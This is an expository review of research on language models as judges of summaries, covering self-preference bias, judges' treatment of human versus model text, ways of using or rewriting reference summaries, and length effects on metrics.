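*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether self-preference depends on *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. Neither term implies that a model has a sense of self.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers matched the layout of the references closely by asking for one sentence of at most 30 words for XSum and three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail, then removing bullet marks and final punctuation. Any preference therefore had to come from wording or content rather than visible layout.

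Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or the human writer. In one test it picked the summary it preferred, and in another the one it identified as its own. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave to its own summary. An average of 0.5 means no preference in the first test and no recognition in the second.

| Judge | XSum, recognition | XSum, preference | CNN/DM, recognition | CNN/DM, preference |
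|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all showed their strongest self-preference against human summaries. Only GPT-4 strongly preferred its own summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, it chose its own summary in both presentation orders in 88% of pairs and the other summary in both orders in 3%. GPT-3.5 slightly preferred other summaries on that dataset. Llama 2's results reveal little about its preference because its answer usually changed when the order did.

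That last result is weak evidence of bias. Nobody rated these summaries, and readers in other studies had given the references in both datasets low ratings, so GPT-4 may have been right to prefer its own. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this gap but point to indirect evidence from pairs of models. When two models judge the same two summaries, one written by each, the probabilities they give their own summaries should add up to 1 if they share a standard, because the two summaries' probabilities always total 1. If each model gives its own summary 0.6, the total is 1.2. The totals in the study exceeded 1. This argument doesn't extend to the human summaries, because their writers did not act as judges.

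The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSum, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference for its own text from 0.73 to 0.32, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail, the preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, so something in the text itself, whether quality or form, outweighed the label.

To test whether recognizing its own summaries makes a model prefer them, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 XSum articles to identify its own. On XSum, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Across all the fine-tuned models, the two scores had a positive linear correlation.

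Some of the link between recognition and preference may arise simply because models kept applying the rule they were trained on, whatever the question. After GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer of two summaries, an unrelated task, it had a recognition score of 0.17 and a preference score of 0.19 on that dataset. Training on length should not have made it pick the wrong author so often. It seems more likely that the model was still choosing by length, since every prompt showed two summaries and asked for "1" or "2". Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

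### How much self-preference remains after controls?

A strong model should often prefer its own output because that output is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was correct. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on items the judge had answered badly.

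Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a further control. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the better answer, and may then choose its own by chance. They therefore took cases where the judge's own output was worse than a competitor's, and replaced it with another model's output that was also worse than the competitor's. The difference is the part due to authorship:

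excess self-preference = p(chooses its own worse text) − p(chooses another model's worse text)

They re-ran four earlier studies in this way. For one of them, by Panickssery and colleagues, they used GPT-5 to determine which summary was better. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative bias. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 38%, of which only 5 percentage points were excess. For Gemma 2 9B, the excess was 23 of 44 points.

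The newest test on summaries also found no sign that a judge favours its own. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian* at matched lengths. One of these models, GPT-OSS-120b, was also one of the four judges. With the article first in the prompt and no ties allowed, its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other three were. In the other three set-ups, the two figures differed by at most 1.5 points.

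The choice of judge mattered about ten times as much as whether the judge had written one of the summaries. GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3's summaries 13 to 16 points above the average of the other judges, while GPT-OSS-120b rated them 10 to 15 points below. Because only one model both wrote and judged summaries, the study could have missed a small self-preference.

None of these controls tests whether judges share a preference for text by language models over text by people. Such a preference would benefit a judge's own summary and another model's alike, so the method of Roytburg and colleagues would subtract it. A shared preference is plausible because self-preference depends partly on form. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models, found that response style and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training both influence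 it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but cautions that the bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping text.

### Nine small judges and the human summary

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, looked for such a shared preference in more than 94,000 judgments. Their nine judges had about 1 to 12 billion parameters and included versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They used 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 276 from WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. To limit the effect of length, they kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for summaries of around 100 words.

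The researchers gave each judge the source with one human and one model summary and had it choose the better summary. They ran each comparison with the summaries in both orders, counting a choice only if it stayed the same and otherwise recording a tie. They measured how similar the two summaries were by averaging two ROUGE and two BLEU scores.

The judges rarely chose the human summary, however similar it was to the model's. All but the smallest judge preferred the model's summary more strongly as the overlap between the two fell. The judges even favoured summaries by Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study. The researchers conclude that text from different language models may share a stylistic marker that judges prefer.

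The trend is weak evidence of bias, because even a fair judge would produce part of it. When two summaries are nearly identical, a judge has no reason to consistently prefer either, so almost every pair is a tie. As the summaries diverge, they differ more in quality, so the judge makes more clear choices. If the model's summaries were usually better, their share of those choices would rise as overlap fell, even with a fair judge.

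The type of model text also changes as similarity rises. Ordinary model summaries scored below 0.55 for similarity. To fill the upper range, the researchers gave models the human summary and asked them to rephrase it while keeping as many long phrases as possible. These rephrasings have the same selection of facts as the human summary, including its mistakes. Mistral chose the model's text in fewer than a quarter of pairs once similarity passed 0.5, close to where rephrasings replace ordinary summaries. The drop may therefore be due as much to the change in content as to the closer wording.

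Low overlap can also mean that the reference is poor. If a CNN/DailyMail reference mentions another article or leaves out the main event, a good summary will share few words with it, and a judge should prefer the good summary. Fang and colleagues had no human ratings and only one human summary per article, so they could not tell whether a judge's preference reflected a poor reference or bias. The references in their CNN/DailyMail sample were also unusually long, at about twice the typical length for that dataset.

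It remains hard to explain by quality alone why the judges so rarely chose the human summary, even over the output of a model with 1 billion parameters. Near-unanimity alone doesn't show whether the judges were wrong, but readers' ratings of the same pairs would. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), three judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters chose an LLM's summary over those of four older extractive programs in all 1,000 comparisons with each program. That study attributes the result to the LLM summaries' better quality, which is plausible because the older programs only select sentences. The result rules out the explanation that these judges simply reward copying from the source, as BARTScore tends to.

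### When frontier models preferred the human summaries

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu and colleagues) reports almost the opposite result. The five frontier models that wrote summaries for the study also served as judges. Each judge received the source document and six summaries, one by a human and five by the models, unlabeled and in random order. It rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The researchers excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries from that model's results.

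Across 11,499 documents, human summaries won 70% to 95% of the LLM judges' comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. Crowd workers, who read 1,820 of the documents, had preferred them in 66% to 90%. The researchers counted each crowd worker's ranking separately but averaged the judges' rankings before counting wins, which makes results more decisive. For example, if each of three raters independently prefers the human summary 70% of the time, a majority will prefer it 78% of the time. The judges' higher figures therefore don't show that they favoured human summaries more strongly than the crowd did.

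For individual criteria, the judges agreed with the crowd on 72% to 84% of pairs. Some of that agreement could come from both putting the human summary first. Six summaries form 15 pairs, and five of those include the human one. Two raters who both put it first and ranked the model summaries at random would agree on those five pairs and, on average, half of the other ten, or 67% in all. Agreement above that level has to come partly from ranking the model summaries similarly.

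Coherence tests more directly for a preference for model style. The crowd rated both GPT-5.4 and Claude at least 0.13 points above the human summaries, while the judges rated Claude 0.12 points above them and GPT-5.4 0.02 points below. So on the criterion most closely tied to form, the judges rated human summaries slightly more favorably relative to these two models than the crowd did. Claude and Kimi led on coherence, and Claude and Gemini on conciseness, but several of these gaps were not statistically significant.

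The models did favour their own summaries. Liu and colleagues also calculated the gap between human and model summaries with the models' ratings of their own summaries included. That figure averages five judges and the figure without self-ratings averages four, so five times the difference between them gives how far a model's own ratings departed from the average of the other four judges. The table gives the result for faithfulness.

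| Model | Human lead, own ratings excluded | Human lead, own ratings included | Shift in the model's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The same calculation gives an average shift of 0.71 points for faithfulness, 0.40 for coherence, 0.37 for conciseness and 0.32 for informativeness. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between judges, of the kind Zarei and colleagues measured, but all 20 shifts favour the model's own summaries. Liu and colleagues observe that self-ratings reversed the order only on coherence and conciseness, but this is because the gaps there were already small. The largest shifts were on faithfulness, where a reader might expect a judge to be most objective.

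The researchers note that leaving out self-ratings does not remove a preference for model-written summaries that all the judges might share. If they did share one, it was too weak to stop human summaries from winning. The published references may also have been in the judges' training data, and that familiarity could have helped the human summaries. The study reports ratings by people for the 120 newly written summaries, and those ratings can't show whether the judges would have favoured unfamiliar human text as strongly.

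### How the human and model summaries differed

Liu and colleagues measured the form of the summaries with seven statistics. The table shows how much higher or lower the human summaries scored than the models', as a range across models and datasets.

| Property | What the statistic measures | Human minus model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Share of different words in the whole text | +0.08 to +0.28 |
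| Vocabulary, adjusted for length | The same share within a moving window of 50 words | +0.06 to +0.21 |
| Sentence structure | Depth of grammatical nesting | +0.05 to +0.24 |
| Noun phrases | Modifiers attached to each noun | +0.04 to +0.19 |
| Links between sentences | Similarity of neighbouring sentences | +0.03 to +0.26 |
| Order | How closely the summary follows the source's order | −0.19 to −0.03 |
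| Compression | Length as a share of the source | −0.20 to −0.03 |

The 50-word window adjusts for length, since the human summaries were shorter and a short text repeats fewer words than a long one. The human summaries still had a more varied vocabulary after this adjustment. Human writers also put more into each sentence.

These differences fit the ratings. Simple sentences in a familiar order are easy to follow, which may be why readers found some models' summaries more coherent, and dense sentences can hold more information. But neighbouring sentences were more alike in the human summaries, so a metric based on sentence similarity would have ranked the human summaries as more coherent than the models', contrary to the crowd's ratings.

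Human writers also add background that is not in the source, which puts them at a disadvantage when an evaluator checks facts against the source alone. Liu and colleagues showed this with four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and verify each one. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with news reports for general readers, the human texts scored 0.69 and the models' texts 0.72 to 0.75 when only the paper counted as evidence. When the methods could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level of human summaries on the four other datasets, where they led by about 0.06 even without web evidence. A judge that sees only the source may therefore treat helpful background as made up.

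### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Judges | Human summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | GPT-4 | By freelance writers, for news articles | Model ahead by less than 0.25 points out of 5 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | XSum and CNN/DailyMail references | Self-preference strongest against human text |
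| Fang and colleagues | Nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters | CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum references | Human text rarely chosen |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | Five frontier models | References for novels, science, news, talks and law | Human text wins 70% to 95% |

The quality of the human summaries explains much of the pattern. Human text did badly with the judges where it consisted mostly of news references that readers also rate poorly, and well where the crowd preferred it too. GPT-4 gave nearly equal scores to the freelance writers' summaries and the model's, which readers liked equally well. In the two studies that had human ratings, the judges' results were close to the readers'. But quality can't account for the whole pattern, because the small judges also seldom chose WikiSum's human summaries, which don't share the known faults of the news highlights.

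Stronger judges may also be fairer, though the evidence is mixed. Small models are poor at checking a summary against a long source, and a judge that can't compare the content may favor a familiar style instead. But in the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was the strongest judge and had the strongest self-preference. It probably also wrote better summaries than Llama 2, so its ratings don't show whether its skill made it more biased or whether it preferred its own summaries because they were better. Running the 2026 frontier models on the pairs used by Fang and colleagues would separate the effect of the judge's strength from the effect of the choice of documents.

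Using separate criteria seems to matter less than one might expect, since the human summaries' wins of 70% to 95% come from an overall ranking. However, the judges had just rated four criteria, two of them about content, which may have led them to give content more weight in the ranking. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, asked only for the name of the best summary, without defining "best".

When Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length, the advantage of human summaries was larger for longer papers. On informativeness, the judges scored human summaries 0.18 points above model summaries for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, model summaries were 0.03 points ahead for the shortest papers and 0.13 behind for the longest. CNN/DailyMail articles are far shorter than research papers or novels, so a model can cover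 most of what matters in them, and style decides more of the comparisons.

On short news articles with two competent summaries, a judge's bias of a few tenths of a point can therefore decide which one wins, while on long documents it would usually only narrow a human lead. The comparison is also hardest on informativeness, the criterion where human writers did best. Zarei and colleagues showed judges the same two model summaries in both orders. The judges contradicted themselves in a median of 43% of cases on informativeness but only 4% on fluency, even with ties allowed and a written analysis beforehand.

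## Does it help to show the judge a reference, or to rewrite the reference?

A human reference may make up for an LLM judge's mistakes in reading the source document, but it also brings back the problem that the reference and the summary being scored can differ in form. How serious this problem is depends on whether the judge treats the reference as a list of facts to cover, as a model of good style, or as the correct answer, where any departure counts as an error.

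### How the prompt decides what the reference is for

Suppose the reference is the three bullets about the flooded Harwick library: the burst pipe, the soaked books and the closure until 12 May. The candidate is the paragraph that covers the same facts and adds that the council is freezing the books to stop mould. An evaluator could write:

> The bullet points list facts that a good summary should convey. Count how many the summary conveys, in any wording. Ignore length, layout and style, and check all other claims against the article.

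Or, with the same bullets:

> The bullet points are an ideal summary of the article. Rate from 1 to 5 how closely the summary below resembles them in content and style.

A judge that counts facts should give the paragraph three out of three, but one that rates resemblance to the bullets should mark it down for its full sentences, its length (41 words to the bullets' 15) and the added detail. Telling the judge to treat the bullets as the correct answer would help it catch a wrong reopening date, but it might then also count the freezing of the books as an error, even though that detail is in the article.

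In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts that show the judge a reference. The RefEval prompt describes the reference as factually correct and instructs the judge to use it to check facts and quality when choosing which of two outputs follows the instruction better. The RefMatch prompt instructs the judge to choose the output that is more similar to the reference, in style as well as meaning.

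Even RefEval favours some forms over others. It includes an instruction to prefer brief outputs and discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so a judge that followed it would penalise the library paragraph for mentioning the freezing. An evaluator whose references are much shorter than the candidates should remove that instruction.

### Judges with and without a reference

Few experiments have run the same judge on summaries both with and without a reference. Shi and colleagues did so on InstruSum, which contains summaries written to specific instructions and records which summary in each pair people preferred. They tested 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges, and GPT-4o wrote the references. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged the summaries using its own references. The table shows how often the judges chose the summary that people had preferred, averaged over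 both orders of presenting the pair. The "earlier" prompts come from a previous study.

| Prompt | 11 open judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt, no reference | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Earlier prompt, with reference | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| New prompt, no reference | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| RefMatch | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| RefEval | 74.5% | 80.7% |

Adding a reference to the earlier prompt did not help the open judges. With RefEval, which explains how to use the reference, they gained 3.5 points on summaries over the new prompt without a reference. They gained an average of 5.4 points across all five collections, most of which are not about summarisation. Judges with up to 9 billion parameters gained 6.6 points across the five collections but only 2.6 on summaries. The gains may be smaller on summaries because the source document already contains most of the facts a judge needs to check them.

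GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own references. This makes sense if a reference helps mainly by adding something the judge could not work out alone. Human-edited references did help the strongest judges evaluate a set of deliberately misleading answers to general instructions. On questions with checkable answers, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges became less accurate when their own answer was wrong, because they used it as the reference.

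In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested human references on SummEval's news summaries and on story endings, which are more open-ended. Their judges were GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on GPT-4's evaluations. The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings.

| Judge | Texts | No reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 0.32 | 0.33 |
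| Llama 3.1 8B | News summaries | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | Story endings | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Story endings | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Seeing a reference helped the smaller judge score summaries but made almost no difference to GPT-4. It made both judges worse at scoring story endings. A story can end well in many ways, and a judge that compares every ending with one human version will undervalue good endings that differ from it.

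Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to low similarity between reference and candidate. Similarity, measured by BERTScore, averaged 0.65 for translations, 0.24 for summaries and 0.13 for story endings, and the benefit GPT-4 got from a human reference fell in the same order. But similarity is not the whole explanation, because it averaged 0.59 for descriptions generated from data tables, yet the human reference slightly lowered GPT-4's agreement with people.

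Neither study isolates the effect of a difference in form. GPT-4o wrote the InstruSum references from the same instructions as the candidates, and SummEval's systems had learned to write like the CNN/DailyMail references. The story endings differ from their references in plot as well as wording, which is a larger mismatch than between a paragraph and bullets about the same event.

### When the judge ignores the reference

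A judge may not follow the reference even when the prompt tells it to. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on question answering by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and asking 13 judges to grade candidates strictly against the reference. With randomly chosen wrong answers to science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The most common failure was rejecting a candidate that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

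The judges relied on what they had learned in training. When the replacement reference matched an error that a judge had already learned, the judge's accuracy hardly fell. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

When scoring summaries, a judge can usefully ignore a false claim in the reference. But the score then no longer measures agreement with the reference, and two judges with the same prompt may apply different standards. Summaries of recent or surprising news are probably most at risk, because their facts are more likely to conflict with what the judge learned in training.

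### Paraphrases written by people

Evaluators can also rewrite the reference, as Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) did for translation in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. Human translators often keep the word order and phrasing of the source, and so do many translation systems. Because BLEU matches words, it rewards these systems for their style as well as their accuracy.

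The researchers had linguists paraphrase the German references for 1,997 English news sentences. The linguists changed little in a trial, so the final instructions were to paraphrase "as much as possible". They had to note the key concepts, write a new version without looking at the original, and then change any phrases that were still too similar.

Across 22 translation systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings (tau) rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and BERTScore's rose from 0.78 to 0.82. On the previous year's data, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

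Paraphrasing the references lowered BLEU scores sharply. The score of the system that people rated highest fell from 43.6 to 15.1, but its rank among the seven systems that people rated best rose from sixth to first. Its most frequent four-token matches with the original references included the German for "he said" plus punctuation, while those with the paraphrases were specific phrases such as "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

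Combining the original and paraphrased references lost more than half of the gain, with a tau of 0.75. BLEU counts a match with any reference, so matching stock phrases in the originals raised scores again.

For summaries, this method should reduce the advantage of a system that has learned to imitate the references' usual phrasing. It can't correct for differences in content, which are more common between summaries than between translations. The library bullets leave out the freezing of the books, so a linguist's paraphrase of them will too, however thorough it is.

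### Ten rewrites by a language model

*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 instead of linguists to rewrite references. Its method, Div-Ref, gives the model ten instructions, each producing one new version of the reference. The changes include a different sentence order, the passive voice, synonyms and less formal language. The evaluator scores the candidate against the original reference and all ten rewrites, and keeps the highest score.

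In one example, the reference has "my most loved fruit" where the candidate has "My favorite fruit". Adding three rewrites to the reference raised the candidate's BLEU from 0.014 to 0.251 and its BERTScore from 0.923 to 0.958.

On SummEval, the rewrites improved agreement with human ratings for almost every combination of metric and criterion. A ChatGPT judge that received the references also improved on all four criteria.

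Keeping the highest score across versions of the reference worked better than averaging the scores. On individual Chinese–English translations, BERTScore's tau was 0.316 with the single reference, 0.342 with the best match and 0.322 with the average over all versions. A rewrite that is far from a good candidate lowers the average but not the maximum. This differs from the result for SummEval's human references, where averaging gave more stable rankings. Ten rewrites of one reference vary the wording but still reflect only one person's choice of facts.

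A GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, and removing the others made almost no difference. This check may have missed errors that the rewriting model was also prone to. Tang and colleagues warn that rewriting technical terms in fields such as finance and biomedicine may introduce inaccuracies. Their ten instructions don't cover changing the length or turning bullets into a paragraph, so the method as tested mainly varies wording and sentence structure.

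Rewriting references with a language model could also make them more like model text, and so favour model summaries over human ones. Tang and colleagues' experiment with image captions partly tests this. In one set of caption pairs, one caption was written by a person and the other by a program, and the metric had to choose the one people preferred. If the rewrites had strongly favoured programs, accuracy should have fallen wherever people preferred the human caption. Accuracy rose for every metric except BERTScore, for which it fell slightly. But the collection dates from 2015, so its programs did not write like GPT-3.5, and the experiment can't show whether the rewrites would favour a modern model.

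### RevisEval: turning the candidate into a reference

Freitag and colleagues made the reference less like the usual translations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead made it as similar as possible to the candidate. Their method, RevisEval, has a language model correct the candidate and uses the corrected text as the reference.

Suppose the human reference is again the library bullets, and the candidate is the paragraph with one mistake, "12 June" instead of "12 May". RevisEval would proceed as follows:

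1. The evaluator sets the bullets aside and gives the reviser, a language model, the article, the candidate and a criterion such as factual consistency.
2. The reviser improves the candidate on that criterion, or returns it unchanged if it is already good enough. Here it should change "June" to "May" and leave the other 40 words alone.
3. The corrected paragraph becomes the reference.
4. A judge compares the candidate with this reference, explains its assessment and gives a rating from 1 to 5. Alternatively, a metric such as ROUGE or BERTScore measures how close the two texts are.

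The table gives the ROUGE-1 F1 for several versions of the paragraph, assuming the reviser makes only the changes described.

| Candidate | Against the bullets | Against its own revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate paragraph | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Wrong month, which the reviser corrects | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| No mention of the closure, which the reviser adds | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| No mention of the closure, and the reviser changes nothing | 0.29 | 1.00 |

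The revision has the same layout and nearly the same length and wording as the candidate, so an accurate paragraph no longer loses points for not being a list. But the score now depends on how much the reviser changes, so an incomplete summary gets a perfect score if the reviser misses the omission. That could easily happen if the criterion is consistency or fluency, since the remaining sentences are accurate and well written. Comparing the summary with the bulleted reference would have revealed the missing closure, despite their difference in form.

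### How well RevisEval works

With revised candidates as references, GPT-4's tau on SummEval was 0.34, compared with 0.33 with human references and 0.32 with none. The Llama judge's tau was 0.32, better than without a reference (0.28) but worse than with a human one (0.34). The gain over human references was larger on story endings, where human references had lowered tau. Revised candidates raised it to 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for Llama, about the same as with no reference.

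One of the stories begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human ending he chokes at a party, and in the candidate he drops some apples he has brought from class. The human rating of the candidate was 3.8, but GPT-4 gave it 1, both without a reference and with the human ending as the reference. RevisEval's revision kept the dropped apples and made the sentences more fluent. When GPT-4 used this revision as the reference, it gave the candidate 3.

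Zhang, Wang and colleagues also compared RevisEval with Div-Ref's ten rewrites of the human reference. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Texts | Metric or judge | Human reference | Ten rewrites | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | ROUGE | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| SummEval | BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| SummEval | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Story endings | ROUGE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
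| Story endings | BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Story endings | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The two methods performed similarly on summaries, though GPT-4 did better with the rewrites. The comparison may understate how well Div-Ref works, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over the ten rewrites instead of keeping the highest.

Rewriting the human reference hardly helped GPT-4 on story endings, where its correlation without any reference was 0.33. Rewording a reference does not help much when its plot differs from the candidate's. Rewriting therefore seems better suited to references and candidates that convey similar facts in different forms, while RevisEval has the advantage when their content legitimately differs.

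The methods also differ in how many rewrites they require. An evaluator can rewrite the human references once and reuse them for every system, while RevisEval requires a new revision for each candidate and, if there are several criteria, for each criterion.

### What happens to errors the reviser misses?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a language model revising an answer is more likely to keep correct passages than errors, because language models are trained mostly on good text. On LLMBar, a test that includes wrong answers with misleading polish, GPT-4o rated the revised answers 4.75 out of 5 for correctness and the originals about 3.2. This supports the claim that revision usually improves an answer, although the rating came from another language model.

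RevisEval also argues that an error the reviser misses does little harm when a judge compares two candidates. It picks one candidate at random to revise and gives the reviser the other as guidance. In its example, candidate A contains an error and two good points, while candidate B contains the same two points and a third. If the reviser starts from A and adds the third point but keeps the error, the revised reference is equally close to both candidates and favours neither.

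That conclusion depends on the reviser adding the third point. If the reviser leaves A unchanged, the reference is identical to the worse candidate. The researchers also revised each candidate separately, and each revision favoured the candidate it came from. When a judge rates a single summary, the reviser has no second candidate that could reveal an omission.

RevisEval might also favour model style when an evaluator compares human and model summaries. The reviser could replace an unusual but accurate human phrase with one more typical of language models, and the human summary would lose points for differing from the revised reference. A model's summary might need fewer such changes. The rated summaries in SummEval all came from automatic systems, so tests on it can't show whether this happens.

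### Summaries by language models as references

In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write three-sentence summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles to replace the human references. They used these summaries both to train BART, a much smaller model, and to score the results.

They trained BART in several ways. One version learned to reproduce GPT-4's summaries, and another learned to assign higher probabilities to summaries GPT-4 ranked higher. Both had first trained on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5. The table shows ROUGE-1 on 100 test articles, with GPT-4's summaries as the references.

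| Summariser | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.4 |
| BART, trained to reproduce GPT-4's summaries | 63.2 |
| BART, trained on GPT-4's rankings | 58.7 |
| BART, trained on the original references | 50.8 |

The researchers also compared the systems' summaries directly on 50 articles, counting a tie as a win for both sides. GPT-3.5 beat the BART trained on the original references by 49 to 2, so scoring against the new references correctly ranked that version last. This corrected the kind of error that had placed BRIO above GPT-3 in 2022.

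But with the new references, the summariser that had learned their form again scored higher than readers' judgements warranted. The BART trained to reproduce GPT-4's summaries almost equalled GPT-3.5 on ROUGE-1, but readers preferred GPT-3.5 by 35 to 18. The same BART scored 4.5 points higher than the one trained on GPT-4's rankings, but readers preferred the rankings-trained version by 39 to 17.

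When GPT-3.5's summaries were the references instead, ROUGE-1 ranked these two versions of BART in the same order as the readers did, at 62.8 and 62.1. Both had trained on GPT-3.5's summaries, so neither had a clear advantage in imitating them. The votes are only rough evidence, since the researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Still, votes of 35 to 18 and 39 to 17 are hard to reconcile with the ROUGE scores.

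Using GPT-4 as a judge did not reliably avoid the problem. When it ranked summaries without a reference, its agreement with the researchers' majority vote on overall quality was 0.11, where 0 is chance. The figure for a majority of crowd workers was 0.17. Liu, Shi and colleagues advise against relying only on language models to compare systems of similar quality.

These results suggest caution about the improvement Xu and colleagues found with references written by Qwen and Llama. References written by a language model can be much better than old news highlights and still favour systems that write like that model. When all the candidates are models, an evaluator can reduce this bias by taking references from an unrelated model. This may not be enough when some of the summaries are by people, because summaries by different language models resemble one another more than summaries by different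 people do.

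## How much of a score is length or layout, and can they be equalised?

Length and layout are the easiest parts of form to measure, but equalising length is harder than it looks because a longer summary usually conveys more facts. An evaluator who removes the effect of length may therefore also remove a real difference in quality.

### Fourteen metrics and longer summaries

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, measured how 14 metrics respond to length. Three models, BART, Longformer and T5, summarised news stories from CNN/DailyMail, how-to articles from WikiHow and posts from Reddit. The researchers used the natural variation in summary length rather than requesting particular lengths. They divided the samples into ten groups by source length and ten by reference length, so that each summary's length was judged only against summaries with sources and references of similar length.

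Longer summaries might score higher because they are better. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the summaries so that the metric compared each reference with a summary of a different document. Length then has no connection with how well a summary covers the reference's document, so any remaining link between length and score must come from the metric.

They also fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the lengths and the score vary together. It predicts how much the score changes when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length. The table gives this predicted change in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

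| Metric | CNN/DM | CNN/DM, shuffled | WikiHow | WikiHow, shuffled | Reddit | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.72 | +0.46 | +1.43 | +0.86 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.39 | +0.03 | +1.10 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| METEOR | +0.72 | +0.33 | +0.84 | +0.47 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| MoverScore | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.70 | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| BERTScore | +0.27 | −0.42 | +0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

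Going from the shortest tenth of summaries to the longest takes nine of these steps, which together add about 6.5 points of ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, or about 4 points with shuffled summaries. The average improvement that papers reported on this dataset was half a point.

BERTScore fell with length on all three shuffled collections. Guo and Vosoughi suspect that longer texts dilute the meaning, which fits the precision penalty for extra text. When summaries were paired with their correct references, BERTScore rose slightly on news and how-to articles, presumably because longer summaries covered more of the reference. A wordy system could therefore gain on ROUGE and lose on BERTScore without being better or worse than its rivals.

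The shuffled figures show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Shuffling makes all the summaries equally irrelevant, so their extra words match the reference only by chance. Extra words in a good summary may match it more often.

### How much of readers' preference is length?

People also tend to prefer longer summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then had people compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose posters had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The people comparing them still tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length.

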